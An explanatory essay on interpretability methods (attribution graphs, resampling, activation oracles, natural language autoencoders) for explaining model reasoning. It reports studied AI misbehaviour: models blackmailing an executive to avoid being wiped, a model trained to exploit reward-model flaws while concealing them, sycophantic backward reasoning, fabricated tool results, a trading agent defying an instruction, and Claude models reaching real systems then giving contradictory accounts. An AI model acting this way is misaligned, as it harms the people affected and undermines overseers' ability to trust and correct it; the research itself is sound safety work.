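The transcoder is only an approximation. For Haiku, its normalised prediction error was 21.7%. In a test with a smaller, 18-layer model, the version with the transcoder chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The test prompts excluded the easiest tokens.

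For each prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each output back in as an "error node", which has no readable meaning. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, from the original run and hold them fixed. With both corrections, the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

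Holding the attention patterns fixed, along with some scaling factors, makes the contributions easy to add up:

contribution of feature A to feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. A "say a capital" feature contributes 1.0, a "Dallas" feature 0.3 and an error node −0.2. The total input is 2.3, and about half of it comes from the "Texas" feature. The attribution graph is a diagram of all such contributions, from the tokens of the prompt to the output token.

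Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, so a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes may become a published diagram with ten boxes.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the features' activations in that model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They label and group the features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

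### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to "say Austin".

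When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of New York and California. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model's likely answers were no longer capitals.

They also replaced the Texas features with features from similar prompts about other places. The California features, for example, came from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. The strength in the table is a multiple of the new features' activation in their original prompt.

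| Features in place of Texas | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | – | Austin, 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because each swap produced the specific answer expected from the graph. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not turn the answer into Sacramento. The result is also better than Dalton's for carries in addition, where probes could read the carries but swapping them rarely changed the sum as expected.

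The swaps are weaker evidence because a model would not normally activate a feature at eight times its usual level. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally into this part of the network. The swaps also don't show how much the direct link contributed to the original answer.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths at the same time. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

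One path estimates the size of the result. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum is near 92". A second path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The full graph also has a third path of medium precision.

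To find out what each feature did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature. A feature for the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band in the plot, and a feature for a last digit shows up as a repeating pattern.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two sums give the feature the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 do, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. A layer of features for particular pairs solves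 this problem.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph and showed that the two paths are clearly separable. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit from the other path. The graph doesn't predict every digit, however. With "ends in 9" suppressed, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

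The same pair feature is active in texts that do not look like sums. In one, Haiku had to complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's most likely completion changed to 1998. This suggests that the model uses the feature for addition in general, not just for problems in the format of the test.

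Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and afterwards asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1" and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains no step that carries a 1 to the tens, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of 92. The explanation would convince most readers and the answer is right, so nothing in the text reveals the mismatch.

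### Three mathematics traces

Haiku gave the reply about carrying the 1 after its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced steps that Haiku wrote before answering, when they told it to think step by step but be brief. The three cases below use floor(), which means rounding down to a whole number. In two of them, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. At the step in question, Haiku wrote 8 as the first decimal digit in all three cases, but the graphs for that 8 were very different.

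| Problem | User's answer | Haiku's written step | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | Features for square roots and for 64, leading to 8 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | None | cos(23423) ≈ −0.8939, "using a calculator" | No visible calculation |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 | The user's 4, divided by 5 |

In the square-root problem, the written step matched the computation, in which the model took the square root of 64 and got 8. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and correctly answered 4.

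Haiku had no calculator, and without a suggested answer it apparently guessed the cosine. It answered −5, but the right answer is 3. The true cosine is about 0.755, so even the sign of the guess was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an incomplete graph can't rule out some hidden computation. For example, the model might favour digits that are common in cosines, which are often close to 1 or −1.

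When the user suggests the answer 4, the model appears in its trace to calculate cos(23423) as about 0.8, multiply that by 5 to get about 4, and conclude that the user was right. The graph shows that the model instead worked backward from the user's answer to get 0.8. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which makes the model more likely to write the 8.

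The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they suppressed each of the five groups of features in turn: those for the 4, the 5, the division by 5, the result 0.8 and "say 8". Before suppression, the most likely next digit was 8, with a probability of 67%. Each suppression changed the most likely digit to 4, 3 or 9.

Second, they changed the number that the user claimed to have found.

| User's answer | Cosine in the trace | Haiku's answer to the cosine problem | Haiku's answer to the square-root problem |
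|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

In the cosine problem, Haiku always gave the user's suggested number divided by 5 as the value of the cosine. When the user suggested 3, that value was false, but the final answer was right. In the square-root problem, Haiku kept 0.8 as the root and 4 as the answer whatever the user suggested, although with some confused second-guessing.

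Anyone who can send prompts to the model could run this second test, which is enough to show that the answer depends on the suggestion. The graph also shows the division by 5, which explains how the model chose a cosine that fits. Tracing is more useful for the guessed cosine, where the prompt contained no suggestion that could be changed. The model's claim to have used a calculator was plainly false, but only the graph gives evidence of what it did instead.

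Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems with a clear idea of what they might find, so the examples don't show that the method would reveal backward reasoning that nobody suspected. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion. That probably depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

### Plans, diagnoses and a concealed aim

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the two papers, compares the cosine example to Haiku writing a poem. In both cases the model starts with the ending and then finds text that leads to it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

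They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the transcoder had no features for some planned words.

In another example, a prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain on the right side of her abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. When asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku suggested visual disturbances and gave suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite and gave a gallbladder condition as the reason.

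Here the stated reason and the graph agree, but the researchers chose a textbook case. In another case, a man was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, but it was unclear from the graph whether the model had compared the likely diagnoses or simply associated the symptoms with heart problems.

A graph can also reveal an influence that a model has learned not to mention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The researchers had also trained it with penalties for mentioning these flaws. One flaw was a preference for poems with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model often added such a rhyme, partly because of features for the flaws. Suppressing those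 features lowered the chance of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

In another case, the same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, as its training had encouraged. The concealed aim had only a weak influence on this answer. Most of the influence came from other features that promoted chocolate directly, which is consistent with a simple habit of adding chocolate to recipes. Such details are hard to find by asking the model or changing the prompt.

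### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They chose the prompts themselves, so the method might work more or less often on ordinary requests. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model computed, and the results apply to particular prompts in a single model.

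Attention is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to explain a choice. When Haiku correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question, the graph can show that the last position drew on the text of option B, but not why, so it leaves out how the model decided that B was right. The same problem could arise if a model had to choose among loan applicants.

Error nodes are another gap where tracing stops, because researchers can see that an error node contributed to the answer but not what it represents or what led to it. The errors are largest for prompts that are unusual or need many steps. A transcoder also has fewer features for obscure subjects.

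A graph is a poor way to explain why a model did not do something, because it includes only active features. In one experiment, Haiku spelled out a dangerous word from the initials of other words and began to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The graph showed what had produced the reply but not why the features for refusing were inactive. To investigate that, the researchers had to compare the graph with graphs for other prompts.

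The replacement may also use a different mechanism from the original, even when their outputs are the same. Haiku normally declines to name the sport played by someone with an unfamiliar name. Judging from the graph, activating the "unknown name" features should also have made it decline to answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues report that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

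Ameisen and colleagues also measured the mismatch more generally in the 18-layer model by making the same change to the original and the replacement and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. However, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features matter, but a long chain of influences needs to be tested separately.

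Reading a graph also takes time and judgement. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and longer to carry out the interventions. Two people might group the same features differently.

For these reasons, a graph that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit. A graph is much more convincing when an intervention confirms a specific prediction based on it, as in the Sacramento example.

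### Which limits have later researchers reduced?

Researchers have made the most progress on extending the method beyond one model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since reimplemented the method, and the library covers Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another open library, for cross-layer transcoders and the graphs built from them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text.

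Outside researchers can now check such results, which they could not do with Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. But these models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so success with them doesn't show that the method would work as well on a leading model.

Attention can also be traced. Four months after the original papers, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns in terms of features and added this information to the graphs. An attention step scores each pair of positions by multiplying a list of numbers from one position with a list from the other. If both lists are roughly sums of features, the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the multiple-choice example, a high score for option B might come from a feature for "looking for the correct answer"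 at the end of the prompt and a feature for "correct" at option B.

This addresses the most serious omission, but many researchers still use the simpler method, which takes attention patterns as given. Examples include *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for plans like the one for "rabbit" in models of different sizes; and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces the features behind what a probe reads. Anyone who uses a graph to explain a choice between options therefore needs to check how its makers treated attention.

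Software now does some of the labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models label the features and sort them into groups. The researchers tested this on one model and 15 reference graphs. They call their grouping method naive because it ignores where each feature is active in the network and the prompt, and which features influence which. The labels help identify graphs worth a closer look, but a wrong label can make a wrong explanation sound convincing, so the interventions are still necessary.

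Transcoders still don't reproduce the original network exactly, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* adds error terms to make up the difference. *ADAG* (2026), which generates descriptions of graphs automatically, avoids this reconstruction error by working with the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why Anthropic's researchers replaced them with features.

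## How far do these methods reach into long reasoning?

An attribution graph explains one token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At an hour per graph, a trained researcher would need about two years of full-time work to read the graphs for every token in a trace of that length.

Researchers would also have to join the graphs. Each one follows influence through the stored activations of earlier positions but takes the written tokens as given. If the answer depends on a line from 2,000 tokens earlier, explaining why the model wrote that line takes another graph, which may lead to a third. The same question can also produce a different trace each time, so even a perfect account of one trace might describe a route that the model takes in only one of ten runs.

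### Swapping features in two small models

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, avoided the problem of length by examining a single position. They used two models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of school mathematics problems. Each model got every problem twice, once alone and once after three worked examples. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as a transcoder does, let the researchers copy some features from the run with examples into the run without. They then measured

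effect = log P(correct answer after the swap) − log P(correct answer before it)

In the larger model, the swaps mostly made the correct answer more likely. In one setting, swapping just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies its probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and the correct answer often became less likely. The researchers conclude that written steps make reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

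The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The written steps were examples in the prompt, and the swap took place in an early layer at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The examples might have helped just by signalling that a number should come next. Features picked at random often worked better than those that differed most between the runs, raising the effect from 1.2 to 4.3 in the example Chen and colleagues give. They think this is because the useful information is spread over many features, but a swap with some general effect unrelated to reasoning could produce the same result.

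The researchers scored each feature label by how well it predicted when the feature would be active, with 1 as a perfect score. The average for the larger model with worked examples was 0.056, so the labels don't settle the question. The study shows a difference between two models at one position, which is far from explaining a trace.

### Rerunning a trace from one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues argue that a single forward pass is too small a unit for studying long reasoning, and use sentences instead. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they picked one right and one wrong trace, then had the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

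Du and colleagues later measured consequential steps in much the same way. *Thought Anchors* adds a filter for reruns in which the model writes nearly the same sentence again, since these show nothing about what happens without it. The measure is

importance = D_KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after this sentence)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 20% after a different sentence and 80% after this one. The sentence's importance is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83.

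One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20 and checked its work. It eventually found that it had wrongly counted the leading zero of the first 6, which is 110 in binary, not 0110.

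Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 would not have shown that the sentence mattered, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the 20 traces, forced answers made calculations look most important, while reruns gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt. As with the line "c = 13" in the triangle problem, reruns give the arithmetic less importance because the model does it in almost every rerun once it has decided to convert to decimal.

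Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. In the base-16 trace, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 with the later discovery of the conflict. But across all traces, the links found this way had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those found by rerunning, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers consider this substantial, because the reruns are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, an investigator's map of which sentences influenced which depends heavily on the method used.

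Rerunning also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the trace, the model writes about 30 million tokens to explain a trace of 4,208. The researchers reduced this somewhat by skipping sentences that came after the answer had settled.

### Motives, hints and names

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested whether the motives a model writes down affect what it does. In an invented scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose him. Their traces may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

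The researchers collected 20 blackmail traces from each of four open-weight reasoning models. When a sentence was removed, the models often wrote the same idea again later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out. They called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

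So writing down the self-preservation motive made little difference. The model may still have had that motive, since every rerun began with the same emails about the wipe. Macar and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that self-preservation played no part.

The researchers also studied traces that never mention a hint. On 40 questions, a model gave a wrong answer more often when the prompt said that a professor favored it. For each question, the researchers chose a trace that ended in this answer without mentioning the professor, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices and no one sentence can be identified as the lie.

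Some of that rise would have happened even without a hint, because the researchers had selected traces that ended in the suggested answer, and copying more of any such trace would make its answer more likely. The word "Wait", which often appears when a model rechecks its reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint, and this is better evidence for nudging.

In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified made the model less likely to offer an interview. When the researchers compared names typical of Black women and white men, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions, averaged over eight résumés. That figure comes from a regression,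 not from reruns, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight. Still, it shows how an influence that is never mentioned in the reasoning can leave a pattern across hundreds of traces, even though someone who read only one would see an ordinary remark about seniority.

### Translating activations into plain language

Reruns show which sentences matter but not what the model computed while writing them. Several recent methods train a language model to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations is positive. The researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder tokens.

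An oracle can answer questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The 2025 paper avoided this problem by testing oracles on facts that were in the model's weights but not in the text. Models were trained on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, and the oracles were then given activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without the training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. On models that had learned to hide a secret word, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. These results show that oracles extract real information. But the oracles were usually wrong,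 and they give an answer even when they have little to go on, so their answers are weak evidence.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces

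error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that this score is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check the description directly. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means rebuilding each activation perfectly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check some of the descriptions' claims against the text the model had been reading, and many were false. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses.

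In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and drawn on that result. The researchers used this lead to decide where to apply an attribution graph, which takes more effort to produce. The graph supported the explanation, with features for "ends in 91" already active while the model was processing the problem.

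*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares the reconstruction with only one activation, so nothing in training requires a description to rule out other accounts of that activation. The title of another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), summarizes this concern. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately instead of relying on the overall score. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal to cover the whole range of activations that fit a description, and report that this curbed the growth of false claims.

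*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against relying on the reconstruction score. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing steps. A description can score well by repeating the text, which is useless to someone who already has it.

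The researchers also tested the method on tasks an investigator might face. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look up a record with a broken tool, and made up the result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts suggested fabrication only about 1% of the time. In another task, the system had to tell whether a wrong answer was due to a misleading mark next to one option. Scores improved early in training and then leveled off, whatever changes they made to the method.

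Describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped with the made-up records until the stretch became longer than the fabricated passage. Averaging made the descriptions worse at revealing secret words, which had appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the model's reply. Anyone who uses this shortcut on a long trace therefore has to guess how widely the relevant information is spread.

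### Can a test change what it measures?

Interventions, unlike probes or descriptions, can show whether a model uses a piece of information. But *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University paper by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), warns that a model may respond to an intervention by changing how it reaches its answer.

The researchers use addition by gpt-oss-20b as their example. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed the second 511 to 611. If the model uses that number, it should now write 641. They repeated this kind of change on 256 sums.

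| Change | How often the model wrote the sum that fits the change |
|---|---|
| Second copy of the number | 21.1% |
| Second copy, with attention patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Second copy, with attention patterns from edited sums | 14.7% |
| Both copies of the number | 100% |

In the first row, the model mostly doesn't use the altered number. When Kang and colleagues made it distribute its attention as it does on unedited sums, it used the altered number in most cases. Attention patterns transplanted from edited sums had no such effect, so the transplant alone doesn't explain the difference. The model apparently relies on the written line in normal runs but on other information when the line conflicts with the rest of the trace, so the edit partly switched off the mechanism it was supposed to test.

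Many experiments with inserted mistakes, including those of Lanham and colleagues, may therefore understate how much a model relies on its unedited trace.

The best reply is that researchers can choose changes that fit the trace. When both copies of the number agreed, the model followed them every time, without any change to its attention. Fit also mattered in the blackmail scenario, where Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. When they instead took sentences with these meanings from the model's own continuations at that point, some kinds reduced blackmail by up to 100%.

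The reply doesn't cover every case. A model that adds well will almost never write 611 by itself, so resampling can't provide that test. Freezing attention is also an intervention. At the step where the model restates its final sum, freezing made it follow the altered number less often, possibly because the transplant damaged other parts of the computation. Kang and colleagues also used sums that the model can probably do without writing, so it has other ways to get the answer. It might have fewer on a harder problem, although they suspect that the side effect would remain because each step is still easy. For now, a conclusion is safest when several interventions with different side effects support it.

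### Predicting a change that nobody has tried

Researchers can usually find some explanation that fits the runs they have already examined, so a better test is whether the explanation predicts the result of an intervention they didn't use to build it. In the swap that changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the explanation passed this test for a single token.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions of a model's activations by editing one from the rabbit poem. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar edits throughout the description, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because the edited description contained the word the model then wrote.

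Another of their tests avoids that weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the result supports the claim that the reward had influenced the choice.

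A similar test could check whether the answer of 19 in the base-16 trace comes from the decimal conversion. If it does, replacing every copy of 419,430 with 1,100,000 before the final calculation should change the answer to 21, the number of binary digits in the new figure. Replacing it with 419,431 should leave the answer at 19. The second prediction matters because an explanation is not much use if it implies that every change will alter the answer. If the model corrected the first replacement, the researcher would have to repeat the test with a less conspicuous change.

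Activation edits should be judged by their effect on the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect of a suggestion in the prompt by editing activations halfway through two small models. Edits designed to match the activations from the run with the suggestion did not necessarily reproduce that run's output. Edits designed to match its output probabilities worked better.

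To be worth the extra work, an explanation based on activations should also allow better predictions than the text alone. Karvonen and colleagues, in the study that trained models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt, also compared methods for reading activations with a baseline that had only the transcript. According to Bazzani and Mossing, none of several such methods, including natural language autoencoders, improved predictions of whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that activations from one run may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better translations of the activations won't help much with these predictions, and researchers will have to run the model on the changed prompt.

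## What should be kept and checked when a decision must be explained?

Investigators can rerun a model on a changed prompt only if somebody kept the original prompt. Suppose a fund manager tells an agent to hold 5,000 shares in a company until Friday. The agent also has a standing rule to sell any share that has lost 10% since the fund bought it. At 13:52 on Tuesday, it retrieves an article predicting that other shareholders will sell before the company publishes its results. At 14:07, when the shares are down 9%, it sells all 5,000.

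In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that the loss would soon reach 10%, so it should sell now. It did not mention the article or the manager's instruction. The model may have applied the loss rule too early, or it may have reacted to the article. It may also never have received the instruction, because an agent's software can drop text when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

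| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | The agent retrieved the article 15 minutes before it sold | The article caused the sale |
| Exact inputs and model version | The instruction to hold was in the text the model received | The model gave the instruction any weight |
| Raw trace | Before placing the order, the model wrote that the loss was a reason to sell | The loss was the real reason, or the only one |
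| Provider's summary | The trace probably discussed the loss | The trace did not mention the article |
| Later explanation | When asked, the model gives the loss as its reason | The model has any knowledge of why it sold |
| Repeated runs without the article | The article makes this model more likely to sell in this situation | The article caused this particular sale |
| Readings of activations | While writing about the loss, the model had information about the predicted sales in its activations | The model used that information to decide |

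If a reasoning trace and a later explanation agree, they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because the same model produced both and may have had the trace in its context when it generated the explanation.

Repeated runs do the most to separate the article from the loss rule. Suppose the fund runs the agent 200 times on the saved inputs and it sells 120 times. Without the article it sells 16 times, and without the loss rule 114 times. The article clearly matters, although the trace cites only the loss. If these rates are accurate,

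share of sales that would not have happened without the article ≥ (120 − 16) ÷ 120 ≈ 87%

The investigator still can't tell whether Tuesday's sale was one of the others. She also can't dismiss the loss rule yet, because the article may be enough to trigger a sale when the rule is missing. To find out, she would have to remove both and compare the result with the 16 sales.

Some of this evidence is lost unless someone saves it at the time, so the fund needs to store the log, the full text given to the model and the model version. Repeated runs and readings of activations can wait as long as the weights survive, but with a hosted model, only the provider has the weights and the readable trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, argues that showing users a sanitised summary is more than a technical choice, since outside auditors may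 need the trace to evaluate a model after its release.

According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws on AI require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

### How Anthropic checked its models' stated beliefs

Anthropic had nearly all of this evidence when it wrote *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

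In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It based this on the traces, in which the models regularly described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

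Anthropic relied mainly on reading the models' actions and traces. It trusts the traces and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that experience doesn't make the traces more accurate. In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the other checks gave good reasons to doubt what the model had written.

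In one check, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. In the original traces, the model clearly drew that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because only the original model's instructions stated that there was no internet access.

The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic points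 out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

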